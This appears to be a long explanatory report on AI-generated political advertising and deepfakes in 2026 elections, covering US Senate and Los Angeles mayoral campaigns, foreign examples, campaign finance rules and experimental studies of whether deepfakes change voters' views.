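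Ossoff called deepfakes in political advertising a "slippery slope toward the destruction of truth in political debate" and said the advertisement should come down at once. That is a heavy charge against a video about a facial, and the missing disclaimer is a stronger ground for complaint. A senator in a salon chair is believable, unlike a man defacing a Bible, and viewers who didn't know the story might reasonably think the footage was real.

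In Ohio, a Republican super PAC used the same method on Sherrod Brown, who had lost his Senate seat in 2024 and was running to return. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes a lifelike Brown at the end of a birthday party, stabbing at leftover cake and pocketing a noisemaker while the hosts complain that he won't leave. The scene's only factual claim is that Brown had lost and was running again, which voters already knew. A cartoonist could have drawn the same scene a century ago, but AI made Brown look real and made the video cheap enough for the group to try the joke in April, seven months before the vote.

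Candidates also used AI against members of their own party. Before he faced Talarico, Paxton had to beat the sitting senator, John Cornyn, in the Republican primary. Paxton's campaign paid for a 40-second video in which Cornyn dances the "Senate Swing" and the "Washington Waltz" with Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat running for the same seat. The dancing illustrated the complaint that Cornyn was too friendly with Democrats. Deseret News (2026) called the video obviously fabricated.

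Showing opponents in embarrassing company became one of the standard uses of AI in campaigns. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans used AI to show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Campaigns have pasted rivals into photographs for decades, but a video can also show the two people getting along, which suggests a friendship more strongly than a pasted photograph does.

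### Invented statements and invented company

The most extreme advertisement came from Michigan, where a super PAC called Front Line Action showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, in a fake family photograph with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs, veils that cover the face. Another scene showed El-Sayed and his half-sister playing a board game with Piker, using cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

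Front Line Action disclosed its use of AI in writing and aloud, more fully than nearly any other sponsor. It told CNN that the advertisement was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements and documented reporting and records", which also covered people associated with his campaign or supportive of it. Including those people allows the group to put a slogan in El-Sayed's living room because of something someone else said. The video shows the cards on his table without attribution. A written advertisement that made the same connection would have had to spell out who said what, and readers could have judged how close the tie was.

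The beauty series and the Michigan case show how little a disclaimer reveals about a video's fairness. The Ossoff beauty series had no disclaimer but was based on a reported fact about him. The El-Sayed advertisement in Michigan had two disclosures that the pictures were artificial, but neither made clear which of the opinions on the cards were his.

An advertisement by Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, made its AI disclosure part of the joke. In it, an AI-generated Governor Josh Shapiro announces that "this ad was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers", and boasts of speeding up their construction after receiving $5 million in contributions. Shapiro never said this, whatever his record on data centres. His spokesperson called the advertisement "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit". The disclosure makes viewers unlikely to mistake the character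 for the real Shapiro, but they may still believe that he received the $5 million and sped up construction because of it.

Bruce Blakeman, who ran against Governor Kathy Hochul in New York, used AI in advertisements both with and without her likeness. One satirizes her policy record without a deepfake, showing a Tooth Fairy who can no longer afford to pay children for their teeth in "Kathy Hochul's New York". Another opens with on-screen text saying that the campaign had asked AI for a truthful Hochul advertisement, then shows her at an expensive dinner and outside a police station where a man offers her crack. The text partly serves as a disclaimer, but it also presents the scenes as revealing something true.

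Some deepfakes contain neither a joke nor a quotation. No Going Back PAC, a group with backing from President Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc., put several artificial images of the Democrat Zach Dembo into advertisements for his opponent in a Kentucky congressional race. In one of them he just stares into the camera. Dembo said he had expected lies about his record, but "I did not expect them to lie about my appearance". Sponsors usually defend an advertisement by documenting its claims, but that defence is hard to use here because an unflattering stare contains no claim. Editors have long picked the worst available frame of an opponent, and AI now lets them generate one.

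### Democratic uses

Democrats also used AI video, but much less. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a largely AI-generated video in which Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sought the Democratic nomination for governor of New Jersey in 2025, fights Donald Trump in a boxing ring. The narrator mentions Gottheimer's actual work for Presidents Clinton and Obama, while the boxing match is plainly a metaphor. Gottheimer sponsored the video, so one of the two likenesses was his own. The video flatters him more than it attacks Trump, and in Daepp and colleagues' four-part scheme it is mainly a soft fake, while most of the Republican cases above are deep roasts.

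In September, Democratic sponsors accounted for 11% of the advertisements on Wesleyan's list and 14% of the spending. They spent roughly $620,000 per advertisement, somewhat more than Republicans did. By October, Republicans accounted for 88% of all spending.

### Why did Republicans make so many more?

Travis Ridout, another of the Wesleyan project's directors, attributes the gap to attitudes towards the technology. Campaigns worry about how their own supporters will react to a new tactic. Ridout argues that Republican voters are more likely to accept an AI-generated advertisement, or at least not to mind it, because Trump and other Republican leaders have championed AI.

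The polls support this only weakly. Republicans are a little less sceptical of AI than Americans in general, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, but more of them still call it mostly bad (27%) than mostly good (22%). There is hardly any room for a party difference on deepfakes. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Even if the remaining 5% were all Republicans, they would be a small minority of the party.

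Differences among professionals may explain more. A separate survey by the association found that 83% of political professionals used AI for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier, and that more Republicans than Democrats used it every day. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the Trump administration's routine publication of AI imagery "a really normalizing force". A study her organisation published in November 2025 found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. Trump's example may have removed that fear among Republicans.

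Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reports that Democrats largely avoided fabricated attacks because they believed voters' dislike of such attacks could make AI a liability for Republicans. Democrats also publicly supported making disclosure compulsory if they won control of Congress, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Making deepfakes while calling for rules against them would have made their candidates look foolish.

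Republicans' larger budgets don't account for the gap between the parties' use of AI. Republicans had $267 million to spend in the Senate races between September 28 and October 11, against the Democrats' $196 million. That was 58% of the two parties' total, but Republicans accounted for 88% of spending on AI-generated advertisements. The counting method may explain part of the gap. If Democrats mostly used AI for backgrounds and stock footage, Wesleyan's coders would have missed much of their AI-generated material. Including it could narrow the gap in overall AI use, but probably not the gap in deepfakes of opponents, which are the easiest kind to find.

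Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that, after the party's losses in November, Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had plenty left to try.

### Elections in other countries

Ireland's 2025 presidential election saw the kind of deepfake that officials elsewhere had prepared for but seldom seen. On October 21, three days before the vote, a Facebook video imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. AI versions of two RTÉ journalists falsely reported that Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, had left the race, and a fake Connolly announced her withdrawal. Connolly called the video a disgraceful attempt to mislead voters, and Facebook's owner, Meta, took it down.

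The Irish video came from an account posing as a news service, while the American sponsors mostly published under their own names. It also depended entirely on deception, because a false withdrawal notice has no effect on anyone who knows the candidate is still running. Viewers can still understand the point of the Paxton video when they know it is fake.

In Hungary, senior figures in the governing party, Fidesz, shared AI video openly. In October 2025, six months before the parliamentary election, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's political director, Balázs Orbán (no relation), posted a deepfake in which the opposition leader Péter Magyar appeared to talk about cutting pensions. Magyar filed a criminal complaint. A real politician might let slip a plan to cut pensions, so this video is much closer to the Irish fabrication than to the video of a senator in a beauty salon, even though a prominent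 official posted it under his own name.

The following February, the Budapest branch of Fidesz posted an AI-generated video that shows a small girl waiting for her father to come home, then his execution as a soldier. At the time, the party was arguing that a victory for Magyar would draw Hungary into the war in Ukraine. The father and daughter are invented, so the video is not a deepfake of a real person, and it is not satire. Among American advertisements, it most resembles the Republican one from 2023 that imagined a second Biden term, which also used AI to create realistic footage of a future that the sponsor wanted voters to fear.

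India's governing party, the BJP, made a similar video before the 2026 state election in Assam. In September 2025, its Assam branch posted AI-generated scenes of the state "without BJP", in which visibly Muslim crowds have taken over the airport, the tea gardens and other familiar places. The video targeted a religious minority. A politician misrepresented by a deepfake can at least publicly deny it, but the people in these crowds didn't exist, and the video's message about real Muslims contained no quotation that anyone could correct.

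The opposition Congress party had caused its own uproar a few days earlier, ahead of the state election in Bihar. Its branch there posted a short video in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's late mother appears to him in a dream and scolds him for using her name to win votes. The BJP called this an insult to the dead woman. Congress replied that the video only showed a mother teaching her son right from wrong. A court ordered the video's removal within about a week. The dream setting made it obvious that the conversation was imaginary, so a disclaimer couldn't have resolved the dispute, which was about whether a party may invent words for a politician's dead parent rather than about deception.

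The best-documented AI videos from before Bangladesh's February 2026 election showed no politicians. In June 2025 the fact-checking group Dismislab identified dozens of short clips, many made with Google's Veo, in which invented street vendors, rickshaw drivers and other ordinary people told an unseen interviewer which party they would vote for. Many of the early clips favoured the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami, and supporters of its rivals soon copied the format. Supporters' pages posted much of this material, with no obvious sign of who had paid for it, if anyone had. The clips did not attribute false statements to real people, so a rule that protects only a candidate's likeness would not cover them. They could still mislead viewers about the electorate, since someone who saw many such interviews might conclude that people like themselves had already decided how to vote.

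## Which supporters, commercial creators and foreign actors make such series?

Charles Curran, a filmmaker who works with AI, made one of the best-known AI-generated series of 2026 in support of Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The videos cast Pratt as a film hero, and his campaign said it had not commissioned them. Many other makers of political series do not back a candidate. They earn advertising revenue from jokes or outrage, and a few work for a state broadcaster or side with a foreign government.

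### Batman in Los Angeles

Pratt became famous in 2007 as the villain of the reality show *The Hills*. The Palisades fire destroyed his home in January 2025, and a year later he entered the race, blaming Mayor Karen Bass, a Democrat, for the city's response. The election is officially nonpartisan, but Pratt is a registered Republican in a city where Democrats outnumber Republicans three to one. His other main opponent was Nithya Raman, a city council member to Bass's left.

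Curran posted the first video on May 5, 2026, four weeks before the primary. The 99-second video turns Los Angeles into Batman's Gotham City. Bass wears the Joker's makeup, Governor Gavin Newsom eats cake, and former vice president Kamala Harris swigs vodka while residents beg for help with homelessness and burned houses. Pratt arrives as a Batman-like hero, a boy throws a tomato at Bass, and a food fight breaks out. Harris also endorses Bass, which the real Harris had done only the day before, according to TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake*. Either Curran expected the endorsement or he added the line overnight, which would be hard to do with a film crew.

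Two sequels cast Bass as Darth Vader from *Star Wars* and as the Marvel villain Thanos. Matt Klink, a Republican strategist, said in FOX 11's *Spencer Pratt reposting AI-generated videos during LA mayoral race* that such videos were not deepfakes, a term he reserved for advertisements that deceive voters. They are deepfakes by the broader definition, although they are also obvious caricature.

Pratt reposted the videos to his large following. Elon Musk, who has 240 million followers on X, repeatedly shared Pratt's posts, and conservative influencers such as Ben Shapiro and Laura Loomer also helped spread them, according to Michigan Public's *Spencer Pratt is 'winning the internet'*. Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, called the Batman video "maybe the best political ad of the year".

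News reports give the number of views only as "millions". Los Angeles voters cast 853,892 votes in the mayoral primary, so many of those views must have been repeats or come from people who did not vote in it.

Other supporters soon copied the idea. A group called Latinos for Spencer Pratt showed Pratt rolling Bass down the street in a dumpster. A producer known as TBC put Bass in a bare map room with grey-uniformed staff, where she says that "if you think I am giving up this office, you are sorely mistaken". That line is a more serious accusation than the Joker makeup because it suggests that Bass would refuse to accept defeat. But it was Pratt who questioned the June count, suggesting that 43,000 homeless people had improperly voted for Raman.

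Bass called the videos "a very dangerous trend" in a CNN interview on May 13. She said the tomatoes looked like blood and that demonising people could "provoke people who are unstable" (Sanchez, 2026, *What Spencer Pratt’s AI Videos Tell Us About Future of Election Campaigns*, Epoch Times). Labelling the videos as AI-made would not address her complaint, which was about incitement. Raman objected on behalf of the film industry, saying that Pratt was promoting "the very technology replacing the workers he claims to care about". Pratt's campaign did not respond to interview requests from NPR or the Associated Press.

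### Did the videos help Pratt?

Pratt missed the November runoff. On election night he led Raman by about six percentage points for the second runoff spot, but she overtook him as officials counted more ballots, according to CBS News' *Nithya Raman defeats Spencer Pratt to face Karen Bass*. He finished 29,804 votes behind her. Raman then beat Bass in the runoff, 54.9% to 45.1%.

He had still risen a long way since the winter. The Institute of Governmental Studies at the University of California, Berkeley, polled likely voters in March and again in late May, after the videos had spread:

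| | March 9–15 | May 19–24 | Primary result, June 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karen Bass | 25% | 26% | 34.3% |
| Nithya Raman | 17% | 25% | 29.0% |
| Spencer Pratt | 14% | 22% | 25.5% |
| Undecided | 26% | 10% | |

Pratt gained eight points between the two polls, but so did Raman, whose campaign deliberately used human film crews. Both seem to have gained as undecided voters made up their minds. Pratt might have gained less without the videos, but the polls show no surge unique to him.

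The first video also appeared the day before a televised debate, on May 6, so polls can't separate the effects of the two. Jeff Burton, a Republican strategist in California, credited the debate, telling Sanchez that it "showed that he was real" and that AI videos alone do little for a campaign. This is one strategist's opinion, but the timing of later polls loosely fits it. An Emerson College poll on May 9 and 10 already put Pratt at 22%, and the Berkeley poll found the same figure about ten days later, after Curran and his imitators had released more videos. The pollsters used different methods, so a small gain or loss could have gone unnoticed.

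Pratt had also released a popular filmed advertisement in late April, which contrasted the trailer on his burned lot with his opponents' neighbourhoods. Cooper (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Los Angeles may have its own Zohran*, that a group of unions backing Bass was attacking Pratt in terms that seemed designed to make Republicans like him. The unions may have thought he would be easier to beat in November than Raman.

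If they did, the polls supported them. In the Berkeley institute's May poll, Pratt still had only 22% in a hypothetical runoff against Bass, who had 47%. His final share was also close to Donald Trump's in the city, which had never been more than a quarter, according to what the lobbyist Cristina Antelo told Sanchez. The comparison is rough, because a mayoral primary draws different voters from a presidential election, but it suggests that Pratt won over the city's Republicans and persuaded few others.

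He also did not do well among young voters, the group most likely to see his videos in a social media feed. In Emerson's poll, 25% of voters over 60 supported him, but only 13% of those under 40 did. Rick Klein of ABC News had suggested in Haskell (2026), *LA mayor's race*, that some of the people enjoying the videos might not be voters.

The case that the videos brought in money is stronger. Pratt raised $2.72 million between mid-April and mid-May, nearly ten times as much as Bass, after raising only about $540,000 in all the months before. By the end of June he had raised roughly another $740,000. People who can't vote in Los Angeles can still donate, so views from other states may also have brought in money. But his best fundraising period began more than two weeks before the Batman video and also included the filmed advertisement and the debate. The published totals don't show what prompted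 each donation.

### Payouts, audiences and commissions

Curran built an audience before he made anything for Pratt. He began posting short films on X in January 2026. One, which used Lego figures to retell the rescue of an American airman in Iran, drew millions of views. X pays popular accounts according to the attention their posts attract, and Pirate Wires (2026) reported that by late April he had earned $27,000 from X in two weeks. That would pay for about 22 one-minute episodes at the prices in the worked example above.

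The payout predates the Batman video, so it doesn't show what Curran earned from supporting Pratt. It does show that a supporter could help a candidate for free and still profit. But the supporter and the candidate can want different things from a video, because a viewer in Ohio who can't vote for Pratt can still earn the supporter money.

A large audience also brings creators work. A political video discussed on national television is good advertising for Curran's production company, Menace Studio. Some makers are paid directly. Pratt's campaign, for instance, used freelance "clippers" to cut his attacks on city leaders into short videos. Dan Cassino, a political scientist at Fairleigh Dickinson University, thought Bass and Raman were wise not to compete. He told NPR that Pratt had fans who made such material for him "in a way that they don't", so an imitation would look inauthentic.

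Parody channels can run for years because they don't depend on one candidate or one election. The channel Diaper Diplomacy depicts politicians as toddlers. In a video from December 2025, Trump announces a new class of battleships to a cabinet of small children. The soundtrack is his real, unaltered speech, according to Atlanta Black Star's *These Videos Are a Must See* (2025). Using real speeches saves much of the work of writing and voicing a script, and every press conference can become an episode.

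The video resembles a staged quotation, but the toddlers' bodies make it obvious that it is invented. Viewers disagreed about what the joke meant. One wrote that Trump "is actually a child", while another wrote of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, "Baby Pete is so cute". Some viewers can therefore see mockery in a video that makes the politician lovable to others, and its maker earns money from both groups.

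Some commercial makers have no interest in the politics. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a man in Pakistan who earned thousands through Meta's advertising payments from pages that spread racist videos to British audiences. The videos targeted Keir Starmer, the prime minister, and Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, and one of Starmer had about 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. Because the man is Muslim himself, ideology is an unlikely motive. Using AI, he could make the videos without understanding the arguments he was joining.

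Larger operations spread their work across many channels. A study summarised by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2025) found more than 150 anonymous YouTube channels publishing false, inflammatory stories about Britain's Labour Party. Together they had 1.2 billion views, an average of up to 8 million per channel. Many of the channels used AI-written scripts, and some content included deepfakes of politicians.

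In the United States, Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing* traced apparently independent YouTube commentators to a business that hired actors to read repetitive scripts, probably written at least partly by language models. The scripts targeted Democrats and progressives such as Gavin Newsom and Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. One video about Seattle's mayor had about 250,000 views. These channels show that bland writing can attract viewers if the headline makes them angry enough.

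### When does a supporter's video count as a contribution?

Campaign finance rules in the United States mostly apply to money given or spent, but a contribution doesn't have to be cash. If a donor pays a studio $10,000 for a video that a candidate has asked for, the donor has made a $10,000 in-kind contribution to the candidate, which generally counts towards the limit on what one donor may give.

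Whether spending counts as coordinated depends mostly on the campaign's involvement before the donor spends the money. In California, a payment is coordinated if someone makes it "at the behest" of a candidate, which includes payments that the candidate requests or suggests. A candidate does not coordinate the spending just by finding a finished video and reposting it.

Unpaid supporters have much more freedom. The Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance in federal elections, exempts individuals' unpaid internet activity even if they work with the campaign. California, whose rules apply to a Los Angeles mayor's race alongside the city's own, also exempts unpaid online activity by individuals. The usual treatment therefore depends on who pays for the video:

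| Who pays | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Nobody: a supporter makes and posts it in their own time | Not a contribution |
| The campaign | A campaign expense, which it must report |
| A donor, at the campaign's request | An in-kind contribution, subject to limits |
| An outside group, without the campaign's involvement | Independent spending, without a limit |
| A platform, through payouts for views | Hard to classify, since the money comes from neither the campaign nor a political donor |

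If the campaign's account is accurate, Curran's videos belong in the first row, or in the last row if X paid him for them. That account is the main public evidence that he worked independently, because he did not answer the Associated Press's questions. Reposting the videos is consistent with it. Showing coordination would require evidence from before the reposts, such as a message in which the campaign asked for a script or supplied footage.

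The exemption makes sense for someone who writes a blog post or shares a joke. Skilled filmmakers benefit more, because they can donate the labour that makes up most of an episode's cost without it appearing in any campaign report. But if that labour counted as a contribution, regulators would have to put a price on volunteers' time, and people with no money to donate could lose one of the few ways they have to help.

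Rules for advertisers don't cover these videos because nobody has bought an advertisement. A disclosure law that applies only to paid political advertising doesn't apply to a free post, and the Wesleyan Media Project's spending total doesn't include it. If an outside group later pays to promote the same video, it becomes an advertisement. Viewers may see no difference, and a candidate who reposts a supporter's video gets much the same benefit as from one the campaign bought.

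### Makers abroad

A foreign maker is easiest to identify when a government openly backs the series. Zvezda, a television station owned by Russia's Ministry of Defence, broadcasts a satire programme called *PolitStacker* every Friday. Its host, "Natasha", is an AI avatar based on the Russian journalist Nataliya Metlina, and its opening titles show politicians such as Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky as sweets in a box, according to 404 Media's *Russian State TV Launches AI-Generated News Satire Show*. The programme mocks foreign politicians, but it is general satire rather than an attempt to sway a particular election.

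The origins of Explosive Media are less clear. After the war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, this pro-Iranian group released more than a dozen Lego-style videos, many of which drew millions of views. One shows a toy Trump throwing a chair at his generals. *Pro-Iran Explosive Media trolls Trump with AI-generated Lego cartoons* describes the makers as young people who know American internet culture well. Critics have alleged that they have ties to the Iranian government, but this is much weaker evidence than an attribution by investigators. The series appeared in an American election year but is about the war.

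A coordinated network isn't necessarily run by a government. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) identified a group of YouTube channels with AI presenters and invented headlines about Russia's war in Ukraine. DFRLab, a research group that studies online manipulation, described the operation as an effort to profit from public interest in the war. Such a network can look like state propaganda because many channels repeat the same false stories, but a business paid per view also has a reason to repeat stories that attract viewers.

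The same uncertainty applies to many accounts that appeared before the US midterms. The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts on which AI-generated people praised Trump or attacked the "radical left", according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. Purdue University's GRAIL laboratory found a dozen more on several platforms. Tiffany Hsu reported for the Times that neither the newspaper nor the researchers it consulted had found a similar network on the left.

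Researchers struggled to find out who was behind the accounts. Marketing companies now sell such avatars in bulk at falling prices, so even identifying the company that made an account would not necessarily reveal who paid for it.

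## Does a realistic deepfake change what viewers think of a politician?

People who have just watched a realistic deepfake usually rate the politician a little lower than people who haven't, even when many of them suspect it is fake. In most experiments that compared a deepfake with a written version of the same false story, the written version lowered ratings about as much. It is much less certain how long the effect lasts, or whether the politician loses votes because of it.

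### Belief, liking and votes

Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff from the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman who wanted to run against him in Georgia. In the video, Ossoff appears to say that he just voted to keep the government shut down and that he wouldn't know whether this hurts farmers because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram".

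Viewers of the clip might believe that Ossoff said this, like him less, or decide to vote against him. Any of these effects can occur without the others, though people often treat them as the same. A viewer who knows that the clip is fake may still come to see Ossoff as more out of touch. A loyal Democrat may believe the clip, think less of Ossoff and vote for him anyway.

Researchers ask viewers separately whether they think the event happened, how they rate the politician, and how they intend to vote. The last answer is only an intention, which can change before election day.

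### The first experiments

The first experiment on whether a political deepfake deceives people came out in 2020 and reused the Obama video from 2018. In it, 2,005 British adults watched one of three randomly assigned versions. Some saw only the four seconds in which Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, some saw 26 seconds ending with the insult, and the rest saw the whole video, in which Jordan Peele reveals that it is fake. Everyone then answered whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

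Between 15% and 17% of each group said yes, so hiding the reveal did not make people more likely to believe the insult happened. But it did leave more of them unsure. About 35% of those who saw the shortest clip and 37% of those who saw the 26-second one answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal. Every group saw a video, so we don't know how many people would have said yes without one. The word "ever" in the question also covers private conversations, which may have made "I don't know" a sensible answer.

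This experiment measured only a tiny effect on trust in news, though later researchers often cite it as evidence that deepfakes reduce that trust. The deceptive clips made an extra 8.5% of participants unsure, and unsure participants scored 0.175 points lower on a four-point scale of trust in news on social media. Multiplying the two gives an average loss of 0.015 points. The researchers randomly assigned only the clips, so unsure participants may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their trust, although the researchers adjusted for participants' earlier trust in such news.

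In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) measured how a deepfake affected viewers' liking of a leading politician from the CDA, the Dutch Christian Democratic party. In five seconds of altered television footage, he makes a pun on the crucifixion, asking people not to "crucify" him for something. In October 2019, 278 people watched either this clip or the original footage. Those who saw the deepfake gave him an average of 4.31 on a seven-point scale, while the others gave him 4.62, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. Ratings of his party differed too little to rule out chance.

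The clearest drop was among viewers who weren't religious, although Dobber and colleagues had expected the joke to do most harm among Christians, whom a hostile campaign would target. They did find a larger drop among devout Christians who had voted for the CDA, but this compared 14 people with 10. They also used a one-sided test, which considers only differences in the expected direction. By the more usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the politician's rating about 8% of the time, above the customary limit of 5%. This is a reason to run a larger study, but very weak evidence that targeting works.

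*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* reports a much larger American experiment, which compared a deepfake with older ways of spreading the same story. Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with a professional actor and industry partners to fake a scandal involving Senator Elizabeth Warren. In autumn 2020, 5,724 people looked through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some groups also saw the scandal in one of four forms: a deepfake video, an audio clip, text or a skit by a human impersonator. Other groups saw an ordinary attack advertisement against Warren or nothing extra.

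The video deceived 42% of its viewers, the audio 44% of its listeners and the text 42% of its readers, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis. If the groups were equal in size, each had roughly 950 people, enough to detect a gap of about six percentage points most of the time, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for video but probably not a large one.

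The deepfake lowered people's opinion of Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or the attack advertisement did. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism research, reported from an early version of the paper that people who saw the deepfake rated her 4.53 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who saw no fake. If the standard deviation was between 25 and 30 points, that difference is 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations, about half the effect in the Dutch experiment. Lucas, one of the researchers, concluded that there was little evidence that deepfakes had "a unique ability to fool voters".

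The technology used in these experiments is now outdated. Dobber and colleagues needed about 25 hours of footage and 12 hours of audio to alter five seconds of video, and they admitted that the politician's mouth sometimes moved like that of a ventriloquist's dummy. Current models can generate a whole scene with speech from a few reference images. Viewers have changed too. Almost three quarters of the people who saw the Dutch deepfake had never heard of deepfakes. Better video should make people easier to fool and greater suspicion should make it harder, so the experiments could underestimate or overestimate the effect of a deepfake today.

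### Is seeing a false story worse than reading it?

Experiments on political video help answer this question, because a flawless deepfake would look just like a real recording. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe an event had happened when they saw it on video. But video was only slightly better than text at changing people's attitudes or what they intended to do. This suggests that even a perfect deepfake might persuade people only slightly better than a transcript.

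The limit may not hold for scandals. An argument about taxes is as sound in writing as on video, but a written claim that a senator took a bribe is only an accusation, while a video of the senator taking the money looks like proof. The results of Viorela Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) fit this idea. The study presented 2,085 people with made-up scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for them, but text alone did not. Conventionally edited videos did as much harm as deepfakes, so the harm came from the moving image rather than the AI.

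By contrast, *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025), an Irish experiment, found that deepfakes of invented political scandals gave some viewers false memories and in some cases reduced voting intention by up to 20%. A first-year student made the deepfakes quickly with easily available online tools, and the researchers presented the scandals to 443 people as video, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that voting intention fell by only 4% after the videos and 13% after the text. The 20% is therefore a worst case, and the 4% is presumably an average over all the stories.

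| Experiment | Participants | Video compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Barari and colleagues | 5,724 | Each deceived 42%; no significant difference in damage to the politician |
| Murphy and colleagues | 443 | False memories in 23% after video and 22% after text; text reduced voting intention more |
| Dan | 2,085 | Video did substantial damage; text alone did not |

One possible reason the results differ is that the politician in Dan's study was fictitious. A bare written accusation against a stranger is easy to dismiss, whereas a video shows the stranger doing something. Most Americans already had an opinion of Warren, so a fake in any format could shift it only slightly. This explanation is a guess, and the written stories may also have differed in length and detail. Still, video had an advantage in one experiment, none in another and a disadvantage in a third, so any advantage is unlikely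 to be both large and general.

### Damage from videos that people doubt

A deepfake can hurt a politician even when viewers find it hard to believe. For *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed 802 Austrians a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a real clip in which she stresses the importance of Christian values in Europe. Another saw a deepfake in which she says that Christian refugees from Ukraine are particularly welcome. A third saw a "cheapfake", which used conventional editing to combine the clip with real audio from other interviews.

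People rated the deepfake about one point less credible than the real clip on a seven-point scale. Yet those who saw it agreed more strongly that von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees (4.01 against 3.47). They also rated her integrity lower (3.54 against 4.06), a drop of 0.3 standard deviations, the same as in the Dutch experiment. The cheapfake produced at least as much of this false belief as the deepfake (4.25), so using AI gave no advantage there. Three other false beliefs, about the European Union more generally, did not change significantly.

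Both experiments compared the deepfake with a real clip of the same politician, so part of the gap may come from the real clip making a good impression. Neither experiment included a group that watched no video, which would have settled this.

Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, including Dobber, followed viewers for longer. They surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021, according to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026). The American deepfake made Representative Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seem to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extremist speech against immigrants.

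In both countries people found the fakes far less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of the politicians fell. The effect had largely faded by the end of the week. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

The harm was greatest among people who had initially supported the politician, partly because opponents' ratings had little room to fall. In Dobber and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, CDA voters rated the politician almost the same after the deepfake (4.89) as after the original (4.95). This may be because their deepfake contained a bad pun about the crucifixion, which supporters can forgive more easily than a speech against what they thought the politician stood for.

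A video that viewers doubt on average can still lower their opinion of a politician. Someone who thinks it is 70% likely to be fake still sees a 30% chance that it is real, and could reasonably think a little less of the politician. Or, if a fifth of viewers fully believe a deepfake and the rest dismiss it, its average credibility will be low, but the believers alone can pull down the politician's average rating. The headline claim that deepfakes work on people who "realize they are fake" therefore needs evidence about those people. Weikmann and colleagues tested whether the false belief about refugees depended on how credible people found the video, and found no significant sign that it did. That gives some support to a subtler influence, such as a lasting association between von der Leyen and the claim.

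Outrageous content seems to be harder to believe but more harmful. In another experiment, with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, a plausible deepfake of a prominent Democrat was much more credible than an implausible one, but the implausible one did more damage. Barari and colleagues also found that outrageous content was harder to believe. Only 21% of people spotted a fake in which Hillary Clinton makes an unremarkable point about an opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised one in which Donald Trump announces his resignation. A campaign that wants its deepfake to be believed therefore has to keep the content mild, which gives viewers little reason to change their minds.

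### Has anyone tested current video?

This research is older than it looks from the publication dates. Barari and colleagues published in 2025 but collected their data in 2020, and the experiment with Pelosi and Buma was published in 2026, five years after its surveys. Weikmann and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023, using a human voice imitator and a phone app that altered the lip movements. None of these experiments could have used the video models that produced the advertisements of 2026.

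The nearest thing to a current test is *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026), a Utah Valley University study in which 632 Americans said how they would vote on an invented ballot measure about federal housing assistance. Each then watched a video for or against the measure, either real or made by students with publicly available AI tools, and answered again. Few people recognised the AI-made videos as such, and these changed opinions about as much as the real ones.

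The result is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers measured the size of each person's change and ignored its direction. If one viewer moves a point towards the speaker's side and another moves a point away, the average persuasive effect is zero, but this method records an average change of one point. It also counts people who answer a little inconsistently as influenced. Because every participant saw a video, the researchers could not tell how much of the change the videos caused.

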